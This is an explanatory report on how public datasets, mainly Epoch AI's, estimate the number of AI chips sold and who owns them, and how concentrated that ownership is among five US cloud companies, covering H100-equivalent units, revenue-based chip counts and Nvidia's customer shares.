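# Who owns the world's AI chips: concentration among cloud companies and how public datasets measure it

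## What it means to own AI computing capacity

Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on the AI industry. Ownership can only be estimated because nobody keeps a public register of owners. Computing capacity, or compute, here means the combined power of AI chips, the data-centre processors on which companies train and run AI systems. What the 71% means depends on the unit Epoch AI uses to add up different chips, when it starts counting a chip, and which company it assigns a chip to when one company buys it and another runs its models on it.

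Training and running an AI model both require an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done in parallel. AI chips specialise in this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known, and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. One chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven. Nvidia's H100, its 2022 flagship, launched at a price of $34,000.

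Researchers count these chips because compute limits what an AI developer can do. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with the equivalent of a million H100s could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. Compute is also the largest expense at the leading AI companies whose budgets Epoch AI could break down, taking between 54% and 62% of what they spend. Chips are also easier to count than talent or ideas because they are physical objects, and nearly all the advanced ones come from a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Governments base some AI policies on compute. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments attach requirements to any model whose training used more than a set amount of compute.

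### From vendor to user

Nvidia designs the Blackwell GPUs that go to Abilene, Texas, and TSMC fabricates them and packages them with high-bandwidth memory, a fast, expensive memory made mostly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia then sells the finished chips, which makes it the chip vendor. Its immediate customer is often a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that the H100 servers Nvidia packaged itself brought in about a fifth of its data-centre revenue, so other companies must have assembled most of the rest. The server maker fits the GPUs into servers, usually racks of 72 GPUs, and ships them to Oracle.

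Oracle is a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run data centres on the largest scale. It installs the rack at Abilene, its biggest data-centre project of 2025 and part of OpenAI's Stargate programme. OpenAI is a frontier developer, a company that builds some of the most capable AI models. It rents the chips in Abilene from Oracle to build them.

A neocloud, a newer and smaller company whose main business is renting out AI chips, could also fill Oracle's role. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, and OpenAI is one of its customers too. The supply chain for Google's TPUs is different. Google designs the overall architecture, Broadcom turns it into a physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, and Google buys the finished chips from Broadcom. The sale of a Google chip therefore appears in Broadcom's accounts, which is important for counting TPUs.

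Of the five hyperscalers, only Meta has no cloud business. The other four rent out part of their compute, and much of the five companies' remaining compute goes to in-house AI labs or to products such as Google's search engine and Meta's advertising recommendations. Epoch AI considers it quite unclear which of these uses takes the most compute.

### Owner, operator and user

A chip's owner, its operator, which runs it, and its user, whose work runs on it, can be the same company or different ones. xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, bought most of the chips it needed and ran them itself in two data centres near Memphis. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only large independent developer that did this. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The roles can also be split among three companies. Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, so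 the neocloud owns the chips, Microsoft sells time on them, and Microsoft's customer uses them.

Epoch AI assigns each chip to the company it thinks controls that chip, without applying a strict legal or financial test. It credits a single company even where outside investors own part of a data centre, and it credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. It advises against using the numbers to work out what assets a company has on its books. This loose definition seems reasonable for measuring who controls the world's compute, but it doesn't show how much compute each AI lab uses. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest consumers of compute, yet they own very little hardware and so barely appear in a table of owners. Google's total overstates the compute available to Google DeepMind, its frontier AI lab, because Google's chips also serve its cloud customers and its search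 engine.

A company can also use a chip without controlling it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer their cloud customers access to Anthropic's models, which they run on their own machines. Anthropic earns revenue from this, but a developer in that position may be unable to switch the chips to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic's total therefore depends on whether it is defined to include these chips.

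### H100-equivalents

Adding up chips one by one would mislead, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. By late 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips but supplied over 66% of the computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate. Most figures in this field therefore use the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which rates every chip against Nvidia's H100:

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip}}{1{,}979 \times 10^{12}}$$

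The denominator is the H100's peak 8-bit speed, 1,979 trillion operations per second. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers. AI work tolerates low precision, and chips process less precise numbers faster. For a chip that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, the formula uses the 16-bit figure instead. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's 8-bit peak as 3,958 trillion, which assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the arithmetic involving zeros. Epoch AI halves that figure because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs do not use sparsity.

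Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 peaks at 1,299 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, so it counts as about 0.66 H100e. At the end of 2025, Amazon had roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at a campus in Indiana that it built for Anthropic. These amount to about 460,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's figure of 470,000 (its chip count is rounded). By this measure, 250,000 TPUv7s would have more compute than the campus's 700,000 chips.

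Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100 as its unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because people can picture a number of H100s more easily than a number of operations. Comparing chips at 16-bit precision instead of 8-bit would seldom change the ratios between them much, because halving the precision doubles the speed of most chips. However, the unit is based on specifications, and chips can fall short of theirs by different amounts in actual use.

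### Sold, installed and announced capacity

News reports about AI chips mix up four quantities that can differ severalfold. Two of them are quarterly sales, which are a flow, and cumulative stock, which is everything a company has acquired up to some date. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's cumulative stock was around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Three months of TPU shipments in 2026 therefore equalled about two-fifths of all the compute Google had acquired by the previous December, so an ownership figure is of little use without a date.

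Sales of new AI compute and the total stock also grow at different rates. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute vendors sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Luke Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total available compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The rates differ because Emberson measures the stock rather than new sales, and starts two years earlier, which includes the surge of 2023.

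Epoch AI calculates cumulative stock without subtracting chips that owners have retired. This probably makes little difference, because if the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, chips more than two years old make up only about 9% of it, and many of those are still running.

Companies own some chips that they have not yet installed. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker. The server maker then needs time to build and ship the server, and Epoch AI estimates that installation can take weeks or months more. At the end of 2025, for example, CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100e in its possession and an estimated 781,000 running, so about 8% of its compute was not yet running because it lacked a building or power. The ownership figures exclude chips that Nvidia has not yet sold. Nvidia's inventory at that date, including parts, unfinished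 goods and finished chips, was worth $21 billion, about 30% of a quarter's sales.

Announced capacity is the least reliable of the four. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would buy 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for Abilene, or about a million H100e at roughly 2.5 H100e per chip. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 250,000 H100e installed by September 2025 and 510,000 by March 2026. Treating the planned purchase as installed capacity would have overstated the site's compute about fourfold in September and twofold in March.

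Epoch AI records a planned data centre only after construction has begun and completion looks likely, and it lists present and future capacity separately. Its entry for *Google Omaha*, a Google site in Nebraska, puts the compute there at 199,000 H100 equivalents in September 2026 and projects 904,000 for the third quarter of 2028. It lists Google as the owner of the chips and Google DeepMind as the user, but marks the user as "speculative".

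### Top-five share and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index

Once every company's holdings are in the same unit and at the same date, two summary numbers describe how concentrated they are. The top-five share is the percentage of all compute in the hands of the five largest holders. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use, is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares:

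$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares, runs from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly, since 100 squared is 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, which is easiest to see by comparing two invented markets of 35 firms each.

| | Largest firm | Each of the next four | Each of the other thirty | Top-five share | HHI |
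|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 14% | 14% | 1% | 70% | 1,010 |
| Market B | 50% | 5% | 1% | 70% | 2,630 |

In market A, the five equal rivals contribute 5 × 14² = 980 points and the thirty small firms contribute 30. In market B, the largest firm alone contributes 2,500. A buyer who falls out with one of the five large suppliers in market A can turn to four others of the same size. In market B, no other firm is more than a tenth as large as the leader. The top-five share does not reflect this difference because it is 70% in both markets.

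A top-five share can be calculated from five holdings and a world total, but an HHI requires every firm's share, or at least a limit on how large the unlisted firms can be. Public chip data does not provide this detail. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of the world's compute into a category called "Other" and groups all mainland Chinese buyers under "China". Squaring such a category's share as if it belonged to one company inflates the HHI. Treating the thirty small firms in market A this way would raise its HHI from 1,010 to 1,880.

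### The public datasets

Epoch AI publishes a separate dataset for each of the main questions. Its sales dataset estimates how many AI chips vendors have delivered, by model and by quarter. The owners dataset, from April 2026, divides those chips among companies and lists both cumulative holdings and quarterly acquisitions. The users dataset, from September 2026, estimates how much compute five frontier developers use, whoever owns it. Another dataset covers individual data centres. It draws on satellite images, building permits and company statements, and includes an estimated 46% of the compute now deployed. The newest dataset, from October 2026, uses customs and production records to estimate which countries the chips end up in. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older project by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers the ownership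 and location of large AI computing systems. In its data, the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%.

These datasets depend on one another. The owners dataset takes its totals from the sales dataset and divides them among owners. When the data-centre researchers cannot find out which chips a building contains, they infer the type from the owners dataset. The users dataset converts OpenAI's electrical power into a number of chips on the assumption that OpenAI's purchases resemble Nvidia's overall sales. A mistake in the sales estimates could therefore affect several datasets at once, and agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were unconnected.

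## How vendors' accounts reveal the total number of chips

The world total behind Epoch AI's ownership shares comes from its AI Chip Sales dataset, which counts chips from the sellers' side. Six vendors (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer) account for more than 90% of the world's AI compute, and most of them publish accounts. The accounts rarely give the number of chips sold, but they do give revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to get from one to the other:

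$$\text{chips sold} = \frac{\text{compute revenue} \times \text{the chip model's share of that revenue}}{\text{average price of the chip model}}$$

Epoch AI does this for each chip model in each quarter, converts the results to H100e and adds them up.

### One Nvidia quarter

Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into compute and networking. Epoch AI takes the compute part, usually 80% to 85% of the total, and subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services. Nvidia doesn't regularly break sales down by model, but its executives say a good deal about the mix of models on earnings calls.

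From February to April 2025, Nvidia's compute revenue was about $34 billion. Blackwell chips brought in nearly 70% of it, and $4.6 billion came from the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia made for China and that the US government barred from export in April. This leaves about $5.6 billion for the H100 and the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Dividing these amounts by the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges, and ignoring the small deduction for software, gives the following chip counts:

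| Chip | Revenue | Assumed price | Chips sold | H100e per chip | H100e sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (Blackwell) | $23.8 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 640,000 | 2.53 | 1,620,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $5.6 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 219,000 | 1 | 219,000 |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 404,000 | 0.15 | 60,000 |
| Total | $34.0 billion | | 1,263,000 | | about 1,900,000 |

The H20 made up almost a third of the chips but only 3% of the compute, so a mistake in the split between chip models can matter more than a mistake in total revenue. Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI converts the sales figures by spreading sales evenly over time. In the data behind Emberson's growth estimate, Nvidia sold 1.7 million H100e from January to March 2025 and 1.9 million from April to June, in line with the result above.

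Prices are the least certain input, since they come mostly from analysts and the press. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, puts the price of a 72-GPU Blackwell rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. HSBC puts it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. These prices include networking equipment, which Nvidia books separately, and parts that other companies supply. After allowing for both, Epoch AI estimated $35,000 to $40,000 per GPU, then extended the range to $33,000 to $42,000, which it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening".

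Nvidia has published chip counts that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because Nvidia counted the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

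The close match on Hopper is weaker evidence of accuracy than the Blackwell comparison, because Epoch AI adjusted its Hopper estimate to fit Huang's figure. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the team fixed a bug in January 2026 that had made its 2024 and 2025 prices higher than intended. The lower prices implied more Hoppers than Nvidia had apparently sold, so the team raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. The Blackwell estimate, about 15% too low, is a better guide to the size of the error. If Nvidia sold 460,000 more full-strength Blackwells and 300,000 fewer Hoppers than estimated, Epoch AI's estimate of the world total at that date was too low by almost 900,000 H100e, or about 5%.

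### Monte Carlo estimation

Because none of these inputs is exact, Epoch AI uses a method called Monte Carlo estimation. It gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, some more likely than others. A computer then draws a random value for each input, for example 68% for Blackwell's share of revenue and $39,500 for its price, calculates the number of chips, and repeats the process many times. The median is the middle result, and 90% of the results lie between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

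Most of the dataset's 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median, but their width varies by chip. For July to September 2025, the median for Nvidia's B300, an upgraded Blackwell, is 541,000 chips, with an interval of 461,000 to 638,000. For Google's TPUv7, the median is 51,000, with an interval of 24,000 to 78,000. Production of the TPUv7 had just started, so its share of Google's purchases was hard to judge.

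The low ends of several intervals don't add up to the low end of the total. If Epoch AI credits too much revenue to the B200, it credits too little to the B300, and the two errors partly cancel. A more serious limitation is that the intervals reflect only the uncertainties the researchers included in the model. If the method is wrong, the true number can fall well outside them.

### Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese vendors

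Estimates for Google's TPUs use Broadcom's revenue instead of Nvidia's. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that custom chips make up 65% to 70% of this business, which comes to between $8 billion and $8.5 billion. Meta spent about $1 billion with Broadcom that year, which was disclosed because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI estimates the 2025 figure for Google at about $12 billion.

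Google doesn't publish what it pays per TPU either. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then applies an estimate of Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{production cost}}{1 - \text{gross margin}}$$

A TPUv7 costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make, and Broadcom's margin is probably between 50% and 65%. For a chip that costs $5,000 to make, a 50% margin implies a price of $10,000 and a 65% margin implies about $14,300. The same revenue would imply 43% more chips at the lower price than at the higher one.

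Epoch AI also has to work out which TPUs Broadcom was making at any time, and it relies heavily on conversations with experts to do so. The mix strongly affects the compute estimate because the TPU v6e costs Google about 1.5 times as much as the older v5e but has nearly five times the peak speed, so a dollar spent on it buys about three times the compute. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that production had moved to newer TPUs faster than it had assumed. This raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36%, although the estimated number of chips rose by only 5%.

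Google's share of Broadcom's revenue became harder to isolate in 2026. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom started shipping OpenAI's first chip during its third fiscal quarter. Google and Broadcom have also decided to sell TPUs directly to other companies, including Anthropic. The total number of TPUs was a reasonable estimate of how many Google owned through 2025, but not after those deliveries begin.

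Amazon designs its Trainium chips in-house and rents them out instead of selling them, so there is no chip revenue from which to calculate how many exist. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) based its first estimate on the two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi, which it estimated held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. Using a guess that these were about half of all Trainium2s, it put the total at 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million.

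In February 2026, Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". This was far below the bottom of the range, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million in March. Both steps of the first estimate seem to have been wrong. Epoch AI now thinks the two campuses had about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, which would be nearly three-quarters of the total rather than half. The Trainium2 count is now based on a company disclosure, though "landed" could mean delivered or running. Counts of older Amazon chips remain uncertain, with estimates for 2024 ranging from 200,000 to 1 million. Epoch AI had too little evidence to include the Trainium3, which came out in December 2025.

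AMD, Nvidia's main rival among companies that sell AI chips to any buyer, reports its AI chip revenue together with that of its ordinary server processors. It said AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but Epoch AI had to estimate the split for 2025. For the second quarter, it estimated that AI chips made up between 25% and 40% of AMD's $3.2 billion in data-centre revenue. One of the main models sold for somewhere between $10,000 and $20,000. Both the revenue and price figures are therefore much less certain for AMD than for Nvidia.

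Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and instead combines the estimates of outside analysts, who disagree. SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would make 653,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2025. Bernstein, a brokerage, expected 350,000, and Bloomberg reported about 300,000. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 for all Ascend chips combined, though it may have counted only those made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI sided mostly with SemiAnalysis because its work was the most detailed, and estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

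That interval is too narrow. Bernstein's estimate of 350,000 910Cs and 350,000 of the older 910B works out to about 390,000 H100e, below the interval's lower bound. Epoch AI warns readers in its notes not to take the Huawei intervals too literally. For Cambricon, the number of chips is easier to establish than their speed. Epoch AI derives a figure of about 110,000 AI chips in 2025 from the sales count in the company's annual report, but sources disagree about how fast the chip is.

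The estimate for Huawei is probably the weakest, which matters for any figure on China but has little effect on the world total. Bernstein's and Epoch AI's figures for Huawei differ by 140,000 H100e, less than 1% of all AI compute at the end of 2025. A modest error in the count of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would change the total by more than that.

### The world total and its growth

At the dataset's launch in January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e. Later estimates put sales at over 10 million H100e in 2025 alone and the cumulative total at about 20 million by the end of that year. The later total is higher because the January figures for Nvidia and Google stopped around the end of October 2025, and because the estimate for TPUs was revised upward after the launch.

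Both totals leave out some chips, including Meta's and Microsoft's in-house designs, Intel's Gaudi and chips from start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI estimates, based partly on supplies of the memory and packaging that AI chips need, that these add up to less than 10% of the world's AI compute. Meta says it has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most of them are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

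For 2026, the best evidence concerns new sales. Josh You found that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Vendors sold a little over 9 million H100e in the first nine months of 2025. If they sold 2.5 times as much in the same months of 2026, the cumulative total passed 40 million H100e around the end of September, though this is a rough extrapolation from the trend.

Growth was much faster in 2023, when quarterly additions rose about sixfold in a year as Nvidia ramped up the H100. Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not booked any sales of Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

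The two published doubling times, 7 months and 9 months, both describe new additions rather than the total stock. Emberson presents the 7-month figure as growth in total available capacity, but obtained it by fitting a trend to the H100e sold in each quarter since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold growth a year. Most of the gap between the two figures therefore comes from their different starting dates.

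If chip sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the stock of chips, meaning the sum of all past sales, ends up growing at the same rate. When sales growth slows, the stock grows faster than sales for a time, because new sales are still large compared with the stock from earlier years. This seems to have happened in 2025. Emberson's quarterly data add up to about 6.9 million H100e at the end of 2024, so the stock nearly tripled over the following year, a doubling time of about 8 months. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, which means doubling about every 9 months, the stock's doubling time will also approach 9 months.

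Growth in H100e can also understate growth in what the chips can do. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li used an index that also includes chips' memory and the speed of communication between them to estimate the world's capacity to run AI agents. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Vendors' shares of compute

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips made up about 65% of cumulative compute at the end of 2025 and Google's TPUs about 18%. Amazon, AMD and Huawei supplied most of the rest.

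Google's share of new compute has probably risen since. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimated that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second. The compute shipped doubled because the average TPU also became more powerful, rising from roughly 2.1 to 2.5 H100e. The quarter's total, 2 million H100e, is almost three times what Broadcom shipped in the same months of 2025, while the whole market has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the TPU increase contributed to the recent growth in world compute.

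Broadcom's accounts are consistent with this. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* gives its AI semiconductor revenue for the quarter as $16.7 billion, 3.2 times the figure a year earlier. The accounts are not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI's method for counting TPUs starts from the same revenue. The $16.7 billion also includes networking products and chips for other customers.

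Huawei has been losing ground to Nvidia. In the first nine months of 2025, Nvidia sold about 15 times as much compute as Huawei. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much as Huawei.

Shares of compute differ a lot from shares of spending. The table below compares them for July to September 2025, using Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates, with Amazon's sales lowered to match its later disclosure.

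| Vendor | Share of new compute | Share of spending on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 64% | 79% |
| Google | 21% | 7% |
| Amazon | 6% | 3% |
| AMD | 5% | 4% |
| Huawei | 4% | 7% |

Each dollar Google spent on TPUs bought three to four times as much peak compute as a dollar spent on Nvidia chips, partly because Nvidia charges what Epoch AI describes as a relatively high margin. The comparison somewhat overstates Google's advantage because the TPU price excludes Google's own spending on chip design. Even so, two hyperscalers with the same chip budget can get very different amounts of compute, so dividing the world's total compute in proportion to spending would underestimate Google's share and overestimate the shares of companies that buy mainly from Nvidia.

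## How chips are assigned to the largest cloud companies

Nvidia's accounts give a fair idea of how many chips it sold, but not of who ended up with them, and the hyperscalers rarely say how many GPUs they buy. Epoch AI therefore estimates each hyperscaler's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and applies that share to the chip totals. This is the central calculation in its AI Chip Owners dataset of April 2026:

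$$\text{company's Nvidia chips} = \text{Nvidia chips sold, except models for China} \times \text{company's revenue share} \times \text{discount factor}$$

The discount factor, between about 1.03 and 1.06, allows for the lower prices that very large buyers pay. The chip totals come from the sales dataset, so nearly everything new in the company estimates depends on the revenue share.

### Earlier estimates

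Omdia, a technology consultancy, made the best-known earlier estimate. According to Data Center Dynamics, it estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Hopper chips in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000 and Google 169,000. It also estimated that ByteDance and Tencent ordered about 230,000 each, slightly more than Meta. These figures count chips rather than compute. Most of the Hoppers that Nvidia sold to China in 2024 were probably H20s, and 230,000 H20s amount to only about 35,000 H100e.

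Epoch AI had published its own first attempt, *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), two months earlier. You and Owen started with Nvidia's $111 billion of data-centre revenue between early 2022 and mid-2024 and attributed about $90 billion of it to chips. They assumed that every chip sold in 2022 was an A100, the H100's predecessor, and that every later one was an H100. This gave about 3 million H100e, which they divided among companies by their estimated shares of Nvidia's revenue.

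The 2026 dataset has the same basic structure but covers more owners and estimates each chip model separately. The shares were very uncertain in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for one company ranged from 12% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue, partly because Nvidia sells some chips to companies such as Supermicro that resell them.

### Nvidia's unnamed customers

Nvidia publishes its largest customers' shares of its revenue but does not name them. TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that one customer accounted for 22% of revenue and another for 14% in the year to January 2026. Nvidia's quarterly filing lists three customers at 21%, 17% and 16% for the quarter to April 2026. Readers could mistake these for the shares of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

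The published percentages are the shares of direct customers, the companies that buy from Nvidia itself. NVIDIA's *Segment Information* includes distributors, server makers and system integrators in this group, alongside cloud providers and AI developers. A company that gets its Nvidia chips inside a Dell or Supermicro server is an indirect customer. If Microsoft buys some chips directly and others through two server makers, none of the published percentages is Microsoft's total share.

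Nvidia also breaks down its sales by where customers have their headquarters. In the quarter to April 2026, all its customers based in Taiwan, home of the server maker Foxconn, together spent $12.0 billion, and sales to China and the rest of the world were smaller still. The smallest of the three big direct customers spent about $13 billion, so all three must have been American. They could include Dell and Supermicro, but they could also be hyperscalers.

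Fortune (2024) called Nvidia's biggest buyers "mystery whales" and used Omdia's figures to name Microsoft as the largest. Omdia's estimate is decent evidence that Microsoft bought the most chips, but it doesn't show which percentage in Nvidia's filings, if any, belongs to Microsoft.

Nvidia uses purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data to estimate how much its indirect customers buy. In its annual report for the year to January 2024, it estimated that one unnamed indirect customer accounted for about 19% of revenue. In its report for the year to January 2026, it said only that some indirect customers each accounted for 10% or more. Epoch AI relies instead on Nvidia's statements about whole groups of customers.

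### The hyperscalers' combined share

Nvidia's executives often say how much of its data-centre revenue comes from the biggest cloud companies. Epoch AI collected these statements:

| Quarter ending | Group that Nvidia described | Share of data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | About 45% |
| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | Just under 50% |
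| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers | Slightly over 50% |

Epoch AI assumes that these shares include chips bought through server makers, since the statements are meant to describe how varied Nvidia's customers are. That seems right, because so much of Nvidia's hardware passes through other companies that the hyperscalers' direct purchases alone could hardly reach 50%.

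Meta, which has no cloud business, makes the table harder to interpret. Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, supported this reading of "hyperscalers" when she called the January 2026 group the "top five cloud providers and hyperscalers". On this reading, the five companies' share fell by several points within half a year, because the July 2025 figure of 50% implies about 60% once Meta is added, while the January 2026 figure already includes Meta. This is consistent with Nvidia's statement that other customers led its growth in the January quarter.

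Since May 2026, Nvidia has published an actual revenue figure for a category called Hyperscale, which it defines as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. In August, Nvidia moved one unnamed company into the category because of "a change in their business model" and restated the earlier quarters. The restatement made a large difference:

| Quarter ending | Hyperscale share, May 2026 version | Hyperscale share, August 2026 version |
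|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 45% | 57% |
| January 2026 | 54% | 68% |
| April 2026 | 50% | 57% |

The unnamed company spent $8.4 billion in the January quarter, or 13.5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI wrote its method before Nvidia published either version, and put the five hyperscalers' combined share for that quarter at 53%. If the unnamed company is one of the five, the true figure could be close to 68%. The 15-point difference is about $9 billion, enough to buy roughly 200,000 GPUs, or 500,000 H100e, at the Blackwell prices assumed for the sales dataset. If the company isn't one of the five, a sixth buyer spent about as much as Epoch AI thinks Meta did.

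The evidence is mixed. Kress's "slightly over 50%" for the top five fits the May version, which suggests the company was outside the five. But the May version puts Hyperscale at only 45% for April 2025, when Nvidia had said large cloud providers alone made up just under 50%. That suggests the May version left out a company that Nvidia had previously counted as a large cloud provider. Neither document lists the companies in the category, and the category could also include Chinese internet companies.

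In the August version, Hyperscale makes up 64% of data-centre revenue for the full year to January 2026, while Epoch AI estimates just over 55% for the five companies. The dataset may well understate the hyperscalers' purchases in late 2025.

Hyperscalers have continued to account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre business in more recent quarters. In August 2026, Kress told investors that customers outside the hyperscalers would make up roughly half of it. Fortune (2026) gave Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as examples of hyperscalers when it reported this, while Nvidia's executives referred to the "top-five hyperscalers" on the same call (NVIDIA, 2026). For the quarter to October 2026, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) gives Hyperscale revenue as $60.1 billion out of $107.6 billion, or 56%. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*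 (Tunguz, 2026) attributes the other 44% to neoclouds and AI labs, although Nvidia also includes industrial and other business customers in that group.

### Dividing the total among companies

Nvidia doesn't say how its hyperscale revenue divides among the companies, so Epoch AI used analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025. Omdia counted chips, and Epoch AI converted those counts to revenue shares by assuming that the five companies together made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue. For example, Omdia attributed 1.2 million chips to the five companies, including 485,000 to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore had 40% of the chips, and its estimated share of Nvidia's revenue is 40% of 45%, or 18%.

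| Company | Bloomberg, share of total revenue | Omdia, converted | Epoch AI's combined figure | Share of data-centre revenue, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 8.4% | 9.5% | 11% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.4% | 7% | 8% |
| Google | 5.6% | 6.3% | 7% | 8% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 4.7% | none | about 5% |

The last column is higher because Nvidia also sells gaming and other products, which Epoch AI assumes the hyperscalers don't buy. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue is therefore 19% ÷ 0.88 = 21.6%, which Epoch AI enters as 21%. Google's combined figure looks a little high because both estimates in the table are lower, although an August 2024 estimate from Bloomberg also put Google at 7%.

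The agreement between Bloomberg and Omdia is less independent than the table suggests, because Epoch AI chose the 45% to be consistent with Bloomberg's total. Omdia's figures therefore support the relative sizes of the companies but are weak evidence for their combined share. Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly acquired the most NVIDIA GPUs compared to its rivals* puts Microsoft's purchases at 20% of Nvidia's revenue. This may not be further support, because the article also equates the 485,000 chips with $31 billion of spending, or $64,000 per chip, more than twice the price of a Hopper. The $31 billion presumably covers a lot besides chips.

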